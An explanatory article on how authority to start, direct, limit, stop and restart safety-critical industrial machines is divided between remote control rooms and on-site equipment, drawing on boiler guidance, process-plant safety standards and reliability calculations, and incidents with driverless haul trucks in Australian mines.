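# Off-site and local authority over safety-critical autonomous systems in industry

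## Who may command a machine, and from where

Off-site authority over an industrial machine is the power to command it from elsewhere over a communication link. Local authority is the same power held by people or equipment at the machine, and it doesn't depend on an outside link. Most large industrial systems now combine the two. Staff in distant control rooms run pipelines, supervise driverless mining trucks and operate ships from shore, while devices on site can still take some actions on their own. Operators, engineers and regulators disagree about how much authority has to stay on site, especially about whether a distant party can justifiably be the only authority over a system that can hurt people.

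A collision in August 2023 at the Goonyella open-pit coal mine in Queensland, Australia, is a simple example of the problem. Communications failed on a haul circuit where driverless trucks worked with a manned excavator. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. While the operator was on the way back, the link returned, and a truck already in position for loading began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator could not swing the boom clear in time, and the truck damaged a cylinder on the excavator's arm. Nobody was hurt. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) gives the official account, and the trade publication Mining Monthly named the mine.

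Nobody at the excavator decided what that truck did next. The inspectorate followed its account with questions for other mines about restarting: what is the start-up procedure after an outage, does an alarm sound first, and must someone contact the operators on the circuit before the trucks move? A mine may have settled who may stop a truck but not who may restart it, so it helps to treat authority as several separate powers.

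### Five powers and a boiler

Authority here means effective power over a machine, whatever a person's job title. It has five parts: starting the machine, directing it while it runs, changing the limits it must stay within, stopping it, and restarting it after a stop.

An industrial steam boiler is a good example of how authority over a machine can be divided. It is a pressure vessel with a burner, and it becomes dangerous if, for instance, the burner keeps firing when the water is low. *BG01* (2024), guidance from Britain's Combustion Engineering Association (CEA), covers both boilers with an operator beside them and boilers that staff monitor from another town. At a remotely monitored boiler, the powers are divided roughly as follows.

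| Power | Who holds it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A competent boiler operator, present while the boiler warms from cold | At the boiler |
| Direct | Automatic controls for water level and firing | At the boiler |
| Change limits | The owner and control engineers, who must review the risk assessment | Anywhere |
| Stop | Limiters (devices that cut the burner when a limit is crossed), the operator, and trained staff who watch the alarms | At the boiler or far away |
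| Restart after a lockout | A competent boiler operator, in person | At the boiler |

CEA allows more people to stop a boiler than to control it in any other way. People whose only job is to monitor alarms may shut a boiler down, but they may not reset it after a lockout, a shutdown that lasts until someone clears it by hand. Under an earlier version of the guidance, excerpted in PAPERmaking! (2019), a locked-out boiler "can only be reset locally". The stricter rule for resets makes sense because a mistaken restart may light a burner under too little water, while a mistaken stop only loses the factory some steam.

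Whether a machine may restart without a person can depend on how serious the fault was. On older boilers, a "first low" water alarm cuts the burner, which may relight automatically once the level recovers. If the water keeps falling, a "second low" alarm shuts the burner down completely, and a person must find the cause and restore the level before restarting it.

### What counts as sole authority

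A distant party has sole authority only if nothing at the site can bring the system to a safe state when that party cannot be reached. For example, a head office that sets a boiler's water limits has authority over the boiler, but not sole authority if a limiter on the boiler enforces those limits automatically.

None of the arrangements in the boiler guidance meets that test, including the most remote. At the most basic level of supervision, the operator stays within sight and earshot of the alarms. At the two remotely monitored levels, the operator need only attend every 24 hours or every 72 hours. If the link is lost, the monitoring system must sound an alarm under the 24-hour regime, and the boiler must also shut itself down under the 72-hour regime. CEA describes the 72-hour arrangement as "extremely rare", partly because risk assessments turn up unforeseen risks and partly because of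 the cost. But the British safety regulator, HSE, reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers in general in *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), and attributed it mainly to more reliable electronic controls.

The European Union (2026) draws a similar line for mobile machines in its Machinery Regulation. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only order it to stop, start or move to a safe position. The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions by itself, including when the supervisor gives the order. The machine must also be unable to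 operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The European rule lets a person start a machine from a distance if they have an adequate view, whereas CEA's British boiler guidance calls for the operator to be in the room.

### Controllers, control rooms and safe states

Most industrial machinery runs on control loops. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target (the set point), and an actuator such as a valve or motor makes the correction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual arrangements in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). The most common controller is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs these loops from a stored program, usually near the equipment.

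Where equipment is scattered, as on a pipeline or a power grid, companies add a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which connects many field sites to one control centre. The centre polls the field devices at intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), displays the readings to an operator and sends new set points when needed. Between polls, the local controller keeps running its own control loop. If the link fails, the centre can no longer receive readings or send commands, but the local controller may still be able to control the process.

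A remote operations centre is an off-site control room from which staff monitor or command machines. Their powers vary widely between centres and can range from only watching alarms and telephoning someone nearer the machine to steering a vessel or operating its instruments.

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without causing harm, such as a closed valve or a cold boiler. A fail-safe machine goes to that state without a command when it loses power or signal. For example, Spirax Sarco's *UK Product Handbook 2026* (2026) lists a remote stop panel for boilers, typically on a kilometre of cable, that shuts down the burner when its relay loses current. Cutting the cable should therefore have the same effect as pressing the stop button. The European Union similarly requires remote-controlled vehicles and other mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal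 arrives within a specified time.

A stopped machine is not always safe. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a mine where a communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped. Two operators went out to recover them by hand. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, though the trucks themselves had not, and the system was projecting a protective bubble around those vehicles. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward on their last command, just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. The trucks had been in "exception" mode, which is unsafe to approach, and not "suspended". Some machines cannot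 halt safely for long. A ship with its engines off, for example, still drifts. A stop button on board such a machine does not by itself provide local authority over its safety.

A machine has a human in the loop if it must wait for a person's approval before taking a given action. Under human supervision, it acts unless a person intervenes. The two arrangements can look alike while the connection is good. If the connection fails, a machine that needs approval waits, while a supervised machine continues with nobody able to intervene, unless its designers made it stop on loss of signal. Technical writers often use "in the loop" more loosely. NIST uses it for monitoring systems in which a person reads the sensors and sends someone to investigate, and *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places, uses it for operators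 who steer a robot continuously.

### The two positions

Supporters of off-site authority argue first that it takes people out of danger. Ocean Infinity, which runs survey and surveillance vessels from shore, says in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that fewer people face harsh conditions offshore, specialists can support an operation without travelling to it, and a small team can oversee several vessels. In mines, drivers also fall asleep. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate counted 25 collisions or unplanned movements of heavy equipment in the first eight months of 2023 in which the incident report mentioned a microsleep, and 80% of the workers involved were driving dump trucks. James Palmer of BHP Mitsubishi Alliance, the company that runs Goonyella, told the trade journal AMSJ that autonomous haulage would improve both safety and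 productivity. A central room also gives its staff a view of the whole system, so they can make consistent decisions across many sites. Outsiders can also stop equipment that a site has reasons to keep running. In August 2023 power losses led to 38 unplanned withdrawals from parts of Queensland's underground coal mines, and the inspectorate complained that in many such cases crews reset the tripped equipment repeatedly, over days or weeks, without investigating the cause. The inspectorate did not propose remote control as a remedy, but someone with no production target to meet might have refused to keep resetting the equipment.

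Defenders of local authority answer that links fail, sometimes because of a single broken trailer, and that remote operators can miss facts on site even when the link is working. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift on which a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know the truck's path, tried to avoid it too late, and suffered minor injuries in the collision. Some processes also go wrong faster than a warning can reach an office, get a person's attention and come back as a command, and NIST notes that some systems need their computing as close as possible to the sensors and actuators in order to act in time. Steve Yates, an engineer writing about industrial AI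 in NSPE's *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), therefore concludes that "authority must reside where consequences occur".

Both positions have weaknesses. Ocean Infinity itself accepts that crewless systems must be more resilient, because nobody can physically step in at once, and that operators must design recovery in advance. On the local side, the near miss with the two trucks happened to people standing next to them. They had a better view from there, but WorkSafe WA found that they had not looked at the trucks' status lights. It also listed among the contributory causes that personnel could override functions meant as critical safety controls. The remote link is not always the weak part. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends remote control as a backup for when a robot's own software fails, though engineers must then show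 that the link is adequately safe too. The remaining dispute is over which of the five powers a site must keep, and whether equipment there can hold them in place of people.

### Precedent as a test

This argument can't be settled in the abstract, because each side can always imagine a failure that supports its view. Precedent helps because engineers have divided these powers between sites and distant offices for decades, and many of the results are on record. One can look up who could shut a valve and what happened when the telephone line or radio failed.

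Incident notices describe failures but omit the hours of uneventful operation around them, so we cannot judge from the Australian reports whether driverless trucks are more or less dangerous than driven ones. A rule is evidence of what a regulator thought necessary, and regulators can require too much or too little. A design on paper is weaker evidence than a plant that has run for years. An arrangement that suits a boiler, which can be shut down and left cold, may be useless for a ship in heavy weather.

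The precedents are safety controllers in process plants, Australia's driverless trucks and ore trains, pipelines, the failure of the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, crewless ships, microreactors, cyberattacks on energy sites in Poland and on a dam in Norway, robotaxis in a San Francisco blackout, and industrial AI whose permission to act is sent over a network. The same questions apply to all nine. Who could start, direct, limit, stop and restart the system, and from where? What happened when the link failed, or what must happen under the rules if it fails? Did the system have a safe state, and how long could it stay there? Could anything on the site bring it there without outside help? If not, the distant party had sole authority, even if its procedures described the arrangement differently.

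## Process-plant safety controllers that work without a network

For decades, the oil, gas and chemical industries have kept the power to stop a dangerous process on site, and have given it mainly to equipment rather than people. This equipment, called a safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a controller and valves or switches. It is separate from normal control and shuts a process down when it crosses a limit. Engineers estimate how often such a system will fail, so they can work out how much danger a network link would add.

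### A high-pressure trip

On an oil platform, gas separates from oil in a steel vessel that normally runs at, say, 20 bar, about twenty times atmospheric pressure. The control system holds the pressure there by adjusting a valve on the gas outlet. If that valve sticks shut while oil and gas keep flowing in, the pressure rises.

A pressure transmitter used only by the safety system converts the pressure in a vessel into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If its range is 0 to 40 bar, 25 bar gives 14 milliamps. The safety controller, a computer in a cabinet on the platform, compares the current with a fixed limit, here 14 milliamps. When the current reaches the limit, the controller switches off the output that powers a small solenoid valve. While powered, this valve keeps compressed air on a much larger shutdown valve at the vessel's inlet, holding it open. Without power, the solenoid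 valve lets the air escape and a spring closes the shutdown valve, a sequence engineers call a trip.

The whole sequence runs on local wires, compressed air and a spring. Staff on shore may see the trip on a screen, but it doesn't depend on any message to or from them. The design is fail-safe, since a power cut or a burst air line closes the valve just as a high reading does. A broken transmitter wire gives zero milliamps, which is outside the normal range, so the controller can recognise the fault and trip. Many plants fit three transmitters and trip when any two read high, so that one faulty transmitter can't cause a stop or prevent one.

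Different parties hold the five powers over this vessel. Operators start the process and direct it through the control system, from a room on the platform or on shore. Engineers set the trip limit. The safety controller can only stop the process, but it can do so without anyone's agreement. Operators normally restart the process after they have found the cause and reset the trip.

### Why the trip has its own controller

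The simplest reason for a separate safety controller is that the control system may have caused the emergency. If one computer handled both process control and safety shutdown, a single fault could hold the outlet valve shut and also block the shutdown.

Norway's offshore rules require a process safety system in addition to the control system. *ICT security and independence* (Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF for the country's petroleum safety regulator, examines those rules. They require two independent levels of protection, and the safety system must go to a safe state, or stay in one, if a fault could stop it working. Norwegian facilities usually have three safety systems alongside process control: process shutdown, fire and gas, and emergency shutdown.

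The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, and a standard that applies it to the process industries, IEC 61511. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, the general standard is now used mainly to develop products, such as controllers and instruments, that companies then use under their own sector's standard.

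IEC 61508 requires the control system to be independent of the safety systems. To count as independent, they must be unlikely enough to fail together, given the level of safety required. They must also work in different ways and use different types of equipment. They may not share parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could disable all of them dangerously, and they may not share operating, maintenance or test procedures. IEC 61511 is somewhat more flexible. It asks for separation to the extent that the control system can't compromise the safety function, and a note allows shared equipment if a company can show that a fault in it would do no such harm. (Onshus and colleagues were quoting the edition of their time; IEC (2026) reissued the 61511 series in June 2026.)

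Neither standard bans networks from safety functions. But IEC 61508 treats a communication link that a safety function relies on as part of that function, so the link's failures count as failures of the function. Onshus and colleagues explain that engineers can validate the entire link to the standard, which is expensive and uncommon, or accept an ordinary network and put the checks in the devices at each end. Each message then carries an error-detecting code, the identities of sender and receiver, a sequence number and a deadline for the next message. If the receiver detects an error, it goes to a predefined safe state. A stop command can travel over a network as long as the receiving equipment can act on its own when messages fail.

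### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than about once a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when called on.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Worst case within the level |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 1 failure in 10 demands |
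| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | About 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A function's figure must be below the upper limit of its band. Level 4 is rare. Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023), in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles*, associate it with catastrophes and consider it irrelevant to machinery.

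The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. When the parts' probabilities of failure are small, adding them gives a close estimate of the total. Suppose the platform's transmitters contribute 0.0001, the controller 0.00005, and the shutdown valve, which may sit unmoved for months and then stick, 0.0006. The total is 0.00075, which is within the level 3 band. The function must also meet requirements for its design and software development.

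### What a link adds to the danger

A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 hours a year. If the trip logic is moved to an office on shore, the shutdown command has to cross that link. If the valve also stays open when no command arrives, an emergency that begins at a random moment has a 0.001 chance of starting while the link is down and the valve can't be closed. That alone rules out level 3, even without counting failures of the sensors and the valve. For the vessel above, the total probability of failure rises from 0.00075 to 0.00175, and the function drops to level 2.

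Now suppose a person in the office must notice an alarm, decide what it means and send the command. Safety analysts usually assume that a trained person fails to do this one time in ten. The probability that the link and the person both work is 0.999 × 0.9, or 0.8991, so the probability of failure is about 0.101, which is too high for level 1.

Almost all of that figure comes from the person, so a perfect link would only reduce it to 0.1. Analysts would normally assume much the same figure for someone in a control room on the platform. The calculation therefore supports having automatic equipment at the site, but gives little support for adding staff there. Even 0.1 may be optimistic, since Onshus and colleagues note that companies find it very hard to verify that people respond in operation as the analysis assumes.

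If designers make the valve close when the signal stops, a link failure can no longer prevent a shutdown. Instead, the link's 8.76 hours of outages a year cause unwanted stops, which are shutdowns when the process was not in danger. The platform stops about nine times a year because of the link if outages last an hour on average, and about 526 times if they last a minute.

Most companies could not accept 526 stops, and Onshus and colleagues point out that shutdowns and start-ups carry risks of their own. The fail-safe design is still much safer than leaving the valve open, but if a poor link causes constant false trips, staff may start to bypass the protection.

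### When the storm takes out both

Supporters of off-site authority can respond by proposing a second link. If two links each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for one-millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds. That would be good enough for any of the four levels.

The weak point is the assumption that the two links fail independently. Their failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failure of one link makes failure of the other no more likely. Engineers allow for shared causes with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both channels at once. Malm and colleagues give 10% as an example, which means that the two links fail together with a probability of about 0.0001, a hundred times the figure for independent links. IEC 61508 sets 0.5% as the lowest estimate for controller logic and describes anything lower as hard to justify.

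A beta factor still leaves out the worst case, in which whatever breaks the link also causes the emergency. A storm may knock down a radio mast and flood a pump room in the same hour. The calculation should therefore use the chance that the link is down when an emergency comes, which can be far higher than its average over the year. Suppose a plant has twenty emergencies in its lifetime and four of them come during storms that have also cut the link. The link is then down for one demand in five, so its contribution is 0.2 instead of 0.001, even though it may still be up for 99.9% of every year, as the supplier promised. If a distant person must also respond, the total is 0.28.

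A second link helps only if it survives the storm that cuts the first. A valve that closes on loss of signal works much better, because the outage shuts the process down, and in this case a shutdown was probably needed anyway.

Local equipment can also fail together. A flood could reach the safety controller, and sensors on site can be wrong, as they were at the Taum Sauk reservoir. Onshus and colleagues list common location among the main sources of dependence, along with shared components, failures that cascade from one system to another, and systems that need each other to work. Companies often use layer of protection analysis, which estimates how often an emergency will arise and multiplies that by the failure probabilities of the protections against it. Onshus and colleagues' review found that the method takes little account of dependence, and that its users have not verified that the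 layers are independent.

### How much time there is

The calculations so far do not account for how long each outage lasts. The 8.76 hours could be a single outage lasting a working day or 31,536 separate one-second outages. A system that repeats its command after a one-second outage may still close the valve in time, but an outage lasting all day would leave it open.

How long the plant can wait depends on the process safety time, which is the time between a dangerous deviation and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. If the blocked outlet raises the pressure from 20 bar by half a bar each second, and the vessel may burst at 35 bar, the process safety time is 30 seconds. The pressure reaches the trip limit of 25 bar after 10 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds for the automatic trip to work. A shutdown valve that takes 8 seconds to close would finish with about 12 seconds left.

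A plant should not rely on a person on shore to close the valve in time, however good the link is. If an alarm sounds at 23 bar, 6 seconds have already passed, and the valve must start to close by the 22nd second. In the remaining 16 seconds, the alarm must reach the office, someone must notice and understand it, and the command must travel back. If the danger were instead a tank that takes six hours to overflow, staff in another country could telephone the site and have someone close a valve by hand.

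The same 20-second budget limits how far a designer can reduce unwanted stops. The valve might wait 5 seconds after losing the signal before it starts to close, so that brief gaps don't stop the process. In the worst case, the link fails just before the pressure reaches the limit. The valve then waits 5 seconds and takes 8 more to close, which uses 13 of the 20 seconds. A 15-second wait would prevent more unwanted stops, but the valve would not be closed until 23 seconds after the link failed, which is too late.

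### Processes that are dangerous to stop

Closing a valve makes the vessel safer, but some processes can't be made safe so simply. Certain chemical reactions produce heat and run faster as they get hotter. If a power failure stops the stirrer and the cooling pump, such a reaction can run out of control. Preventing this may require keeping the cooling running, adding a chemical that stops the reaction, or draining the contents into a tank of cold liquid. Similarly, a fire pump must start in an emergency, and a floating platform must be able to keep adjusting its ballast to stay upright.

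In these cases a designer can't simply make the equipment stop when the link fails. If the protective command has to come over the link, the link's probability of failure, 0.001 or 0.2 in the storm, remains a probability of harm. The site needs equipment that can work without the link, with its own sensors, a controller that can determine the right action, and a local source of energy such as a battery, compressed gas or a raised tank. That equipment can have hidden dependencies too. Onshus and colleagues mention connections between seawater and firewater systems, and between normal and emergency ballasting.

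A plant of this kind may need to respond to a lost signal in two steps. It could first keep running under local control within tighter limits, then shut down in stages if the signal does not return. In that case, local authority has to include some power to direct the process.

### Whether connected plants are still independent

All this depends on keeping the safety system separate after engineers connect the plant to outside networks. Oil companies connect it for the same reasons as shipping companies, to keep people out of danger and to share specialists. Onshus and colleagues accept that moving staff ashore can improve safety and add that it may be necessary for the industry to survive.

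They reviewed the standards and literature and interviewed companies and authorities to find out whether the connections threaten the independence that Norway requires. They concluded that the requirements "may have been met, however there is no documentation to demonstrate this". Suppliers generally had no standard documents showing that their products could not harm other systems, and the operators had none either. Risk analyses either covered the whole platform too coarsely to reveal shared components, or covered one system in detail but left out its connections.

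The study, first published in Norwegian in 2021, found that companies could not prove an assumption their failure estimates depend on. This matters a good deal for a level 3 function, which would miss its target if a shared fault occurred on just one demand in a thousand. The study does not show that connections had caused accidents or that safety systems were failing.

Control and safety systems were often connected through ordinary shared equipment and software, including operator screens, firewalls, clocks and the tools that engineers use to configure them. Some facilities had a separate network for safety, but so many messages passed between it and the control network that in the worst cases it did little more than reduce traffic. A wrong value can also go undetected. If the safety controller should receive 8 milliamps and trip, but receives 16 instead, it does not detect a fault, because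 both values are within the permitted range.

A data diode physically lets data flow in only one direction, so the plant can send readings to shore and nothing can come back through it. But the equipment behind the diode needs updates, and sending a technician offshore is slow and expensive. Onshus and colleagues found that many companies therefore build another way in, which means the diode no longer guarantees that data only flows out.

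Even a connection that only carries information may affect safety. In one scenario from the study, a worker checks the pressure on a handheld device before opening a manhole on process equipment. The reading has travelled from the platform to a cloud service and back, and it wrongly shows that the equipment is empty. The cloud service has no authority over any valve, but the worker may open the manhole because of the false reading.

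The study recommended that companies avoid sharing components between safety systems and other systems, and put several barriers around any shared components they can't avoid. It also suggested that Norway's regulator treat preventing unwanted data flow as a safety barrier in its own right, alongside preventing leaks and fires.

### The 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia

In 2017 intruders used the networks of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to reach and alter its safety controllers. Some of the controllers detected a fault and went to their safe state, which shut the plant down. Investigators found the intrusion when they looked into the shutdown.

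Both sides can cite this case. The fail-safe design worked, and the attack caused an unwanted stop instead of a gas release or an explosion. But the stop was partly luck. If the altered controllers had kept running normally, the plant might have lost its protection without anyone noticing until the next emergency.

The plant had local authority to stop the process, but outsiders gained the ability to change how the controllers behaved. A safety controller that needs no network to act may still accept changes over one, and whoever can make those changes can remove its ability to stop the process.

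The draft of the next IEC 61508 requires companies to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, according to BSI's web page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. For the precautions themselves, the draft refers companies to separate security standards, chiefly IEC 62443. One option in those standards, according to Onshus and colleagues, is to block remote configuration of the safety system and have an independent third party verify the block. They also describe hardwired safety systems, certified to level 4, that send out status information but whose logic nobody can alter through a computer network. Changing the logic requires someone to be at the plant, which inconveniences the owner but is a much greater obstacle for an intruder.

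The checks on safety messages catch accidental errors such as loss or corruption, but Onshus and colleagues warn that an unauthorised party could manipulate messages without the checks detecting it.

### AI that changes after approval

Unlike a pressure limit of 14 milliamps, which will mean the same thing in ten years, an AI model may behave differently after retraining or after the plant around it changes. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that nobody can assume an AI system is still valid just because it once passed a check. The article is an opinion piece by a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, not a study, but the point is hard to dispute.

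Existing standards were not written for trained models. Under IEC 61508, engineers developing software follow design and checking methods that grow stricter with each safety integrity level. Malm and colleagues explain that engineers do not calculate a failure probability for the software. These methods suit code that a person can read and test against a specification, but much less of a trained model is readable. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), a paper on AI that learns by trial and error, also concludes that conventional safety standards have failed to address the specific features of machine learning.

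ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes between putting AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. The second arrangement fits the older pattern well because the AI replaces the control system and the trip stays unchanged.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software used in safety functions into classes. Roughly, class I is AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards, and class II needs additional methods. According to BSI, the draft covers class I on its own, but class II only in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part of that specification was still a draft when ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on it in April 2026. The draft standard also lets engineers apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs an AI model, whatever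 the model's class. A buyer could easily mistake this hardware rating for a rating of the model's decisions.

None of this is in force yet. Voting on the first part of the new edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the standard in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The 2010 edition applies until then.

*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of machines that rely on distant computers for part of their control, finds that current standards were not written for control loops that run through the cloud. It also describes certifying handovers between cloud and local authority as an unsolved problem. A conventional pressure trip largely avoids this problem because it involves no handover. It runs all the time, whether or not the link is working, and acts when the pressure is too high.

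Koelemij argues that AI may advise, coordinate and optimise, but should have no power to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a similar division for drones and other autonomous machines, with adaptive AI in software and the final physical limits in hardware close to the motors. The design is a concept without a complete prototype, so there is no operating experience to support it.

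An AI system running the plant can make accidents more likely even if it can't change the trip. The expected rate of accidents is the rate of emergencies multiplied by the chance that the protection fails. If the vessel's pressure reaches the trip limit once in ten years, a failure probability of 0.00075 gives one accident in about 13,000 years. If the AI system then raises output by running closer to the limit, and the pressure reaches it every year, the estimate becomes one accident in about 1,300 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. Onshus and colleagues found that analysts usually take their emergency rates from standard tables and that nobody has verified these rates against the plant, so a company might not notice the change.

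## Driverless trucks and remotely run ore trains in Australian mining

A safety controller can protect a pressure vessel by comparing one reading with a fixed limit, but haul trucks move among other vehicles and sometimes people on foot, so danger can appear anywhere on the road ahead. Mining companies have nevertheless divided authority over driverless trucks in much the same way as oil companies have over process plants. Control room staff and central software direct the trucks, and each truck can stop without them. In two incidents described by Australian regulators, trucks stopped and then nearly injured people when they started again.

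Driverless trucks are now common in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region in the north of Western Australia. According to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, about 80% of Rio Tinto's haul trucks there are autonomous. Fortescue, another iron-ore company, told the magazine it runs more than 220 autonomous vehicles, including drill rigs and light vehicles.

### How a haulage system divides authority

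An autonomous haulage system consists of computers and sensors on each truck, a wireless network across the mine, and a central system that tracks every vehicle and assigns each truck its route and destination. The truck steers itself along a predefined GPS course, controls its own speed, and brakes if its sensors detect something in the way. If it loses contact with the central system, it stops.

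| Power | Who or what holds it | Does it need the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Control room staff, through the central system | Yes |
| Direct | The central system assigns the route, and the truck drives it | Yes, for the route |
| Change limits | Mine planners and engineers, who set roads, speeds and restricted areas | Yes, to reach the truck |
| Stop | Control room staff, the truck's obstacle detection, or its response to a lost signal | Only for the control room |
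| Restart | Control room staff, or the truck itself once the reason for the stop has gone | Usually |

The control room may be beside the pit or in a distant city. Commands from either location reach the truck over the same wireless network, so the choice has a limited effect on how the truck operates.

A driverless truck needs to stop itself both when its sensors detect an obstacle and when it loses its network link. Obstacle detection works without a network, but only within the sensors' range. A light vehicle coming round a blind corner is out of range, and the truck avoids it because both vehicles report their positions to the central system. Without the link, the truck no longer has those positions, so it has to stop even if its sensors detect nothing ahead.

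### The distance covered before braking begins

Radio messages often go missing, so a truck can't brake every time one fails to arrive. Designers set a timeout, the length of silence after which the truck treats the link as lost. For example, with a 2-second timeout, a truck travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) covers about 28 metres before it begins to brake. If it then slows by, say, 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 48 metres to stop, or 76 metres in all. A loaded truck on a wet downhill road would need more room.

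A half-second timeout would cut the 28 metres to 7 but cause more unwanted stops. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, lists the time a radio takes to switch between wireless cells as something designers should consider. If switching takes 0.8 seconds, a truck with a half-second timeout will stop whenever it crosses from one cell to the next.

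A vehicle that loses its network connection is also a problem for the trucks around it. A light vehicle travelling at 40 km/h when it loses contact could be 111 metres from its last known position ten seconds later. This is a good reason for the protective bubble that held two trucks still in WorkSafe WA's report on the near miss during boarding. However, someone standing beside a truck may not be able to tell that it has stopped because another vehicle lost its connection.

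### Danger on restart

The autonomous truck that damaged an excavator at Goonyella in August 2023 began to reverse only after communications returned. Australia's Mining Monthly could find no earlier collision between an autonomous truck and an excavator in Australia. Many mines try to keep crewed and driverless machines apart, but excavators are an exception because no manufacturer has managed to automate loading. Obstacle detection is of limited help because a truck's normal work includes driving up to the crewed excavator.

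Besides start-up procedures, the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate asked mines about their rules for leaving heavy machinery on an autonomous circuit during an outage. It also asked whether they had considered equipment that detects when an excavator's operator is out of the seat. With such a sensor, the system could have held the truck at Goonyella until the operator returned to the controls.

In the Western Australian incident, staff believed that none of the trucks in the area could resume autonomous operation, so they gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles there. A truck in "exception" mode resumes by itself once the reason for the hold is gone, so deactivating the last vehicle that had lost contact inadvertently started a truck. To someone on the ground who doesn't check the status lights, a truck in this mode looks much like one that will stay where it is.

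WorkSafe WA listed further contributory causes. The wireless network had limited redundancy, the trucks did not detect a person about to board, and earlier communication faults may have desensitised the operators to the hazard. If trucks often stop for no apparent reason and no harm follows, people may start to assume that a stopped truck is parked.

Mines could make every truck wait after a lost link until a person confirms that the area is clear, but this would be expensive. If a one-minute outage stops 40 trucks and one person needs two minutes to check each of them, the last truck moves 80 minutes later. Mines therefore have a strong reason to let trucks resume by themselves. As a compromise, they could allow automatic restarts on empty stretches of road but require confirmation wherever a truck is near an excavator or someone has entered the area. British boiler guidance similarly distinguishes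 between a brief dip in water level and a continuing fall.

### Yates's reading of Goonyella

Steve Yates, writing for NSPE, treats the collision as a failure of governance. By governance he means the working system that limits what an AI may decide, enforces those limits and records each decision, rather than company policy about AI. He asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation, and whether anyone could reconstruct the sequence of decisions from verifiable evidence.

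Yates's question about authority is a good one because the inspectorate's account does not mention anyone approving the truck's restart. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the incident involved no equipment defects. This is consistent with Yates's reading, since a truck can work as designed and still reverse at the wrong moment.

Goonyella is weaker support for his wider argument that industrial AI runs ungoverned when it loses the network, because local authority was enough to stop the truck during the outage. Moving all the truck's rules into its own computer would not have prevented the collision unless one rule made the truck wait for the excavator operator. To follow that rule and restart safely, the truck would have needed confirmation from the excavator or a person that the operator was ready.

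### Rules for remote supervision and restart

Mine operators, equipment manufacturers and the department drew up Western Australia's code. Courts may use it as evidence of what a company should have known about a risk, but a mine may comply with the law in another way that is at least as safe. The code's general aim is for autonomous operations to be at least as safe as conventional ones, even when they lose communications. An autonomous system should shut down to a safe condition if parts of it fail.

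Eight years before Goonyella, the Department of Mines and Petroleum had identified the danger of restarting. Its code's list of potential risks includes restarting a vehicle remotely "from a position without appropriate situational awareness", approaching failed equipment, and accidentally switching between modes. The code also mentions procedures for checking, clearing and acknowledging a change of mode, but leaves these for each mine to consider. It contains no general requirement for someone to confirm that the area is clear before a truck restarts.

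The code requires a mine to report a truck that moves without an "all clear" or fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start. As with boilers, a mistaken start is far more dangerous than a mistaken stop.

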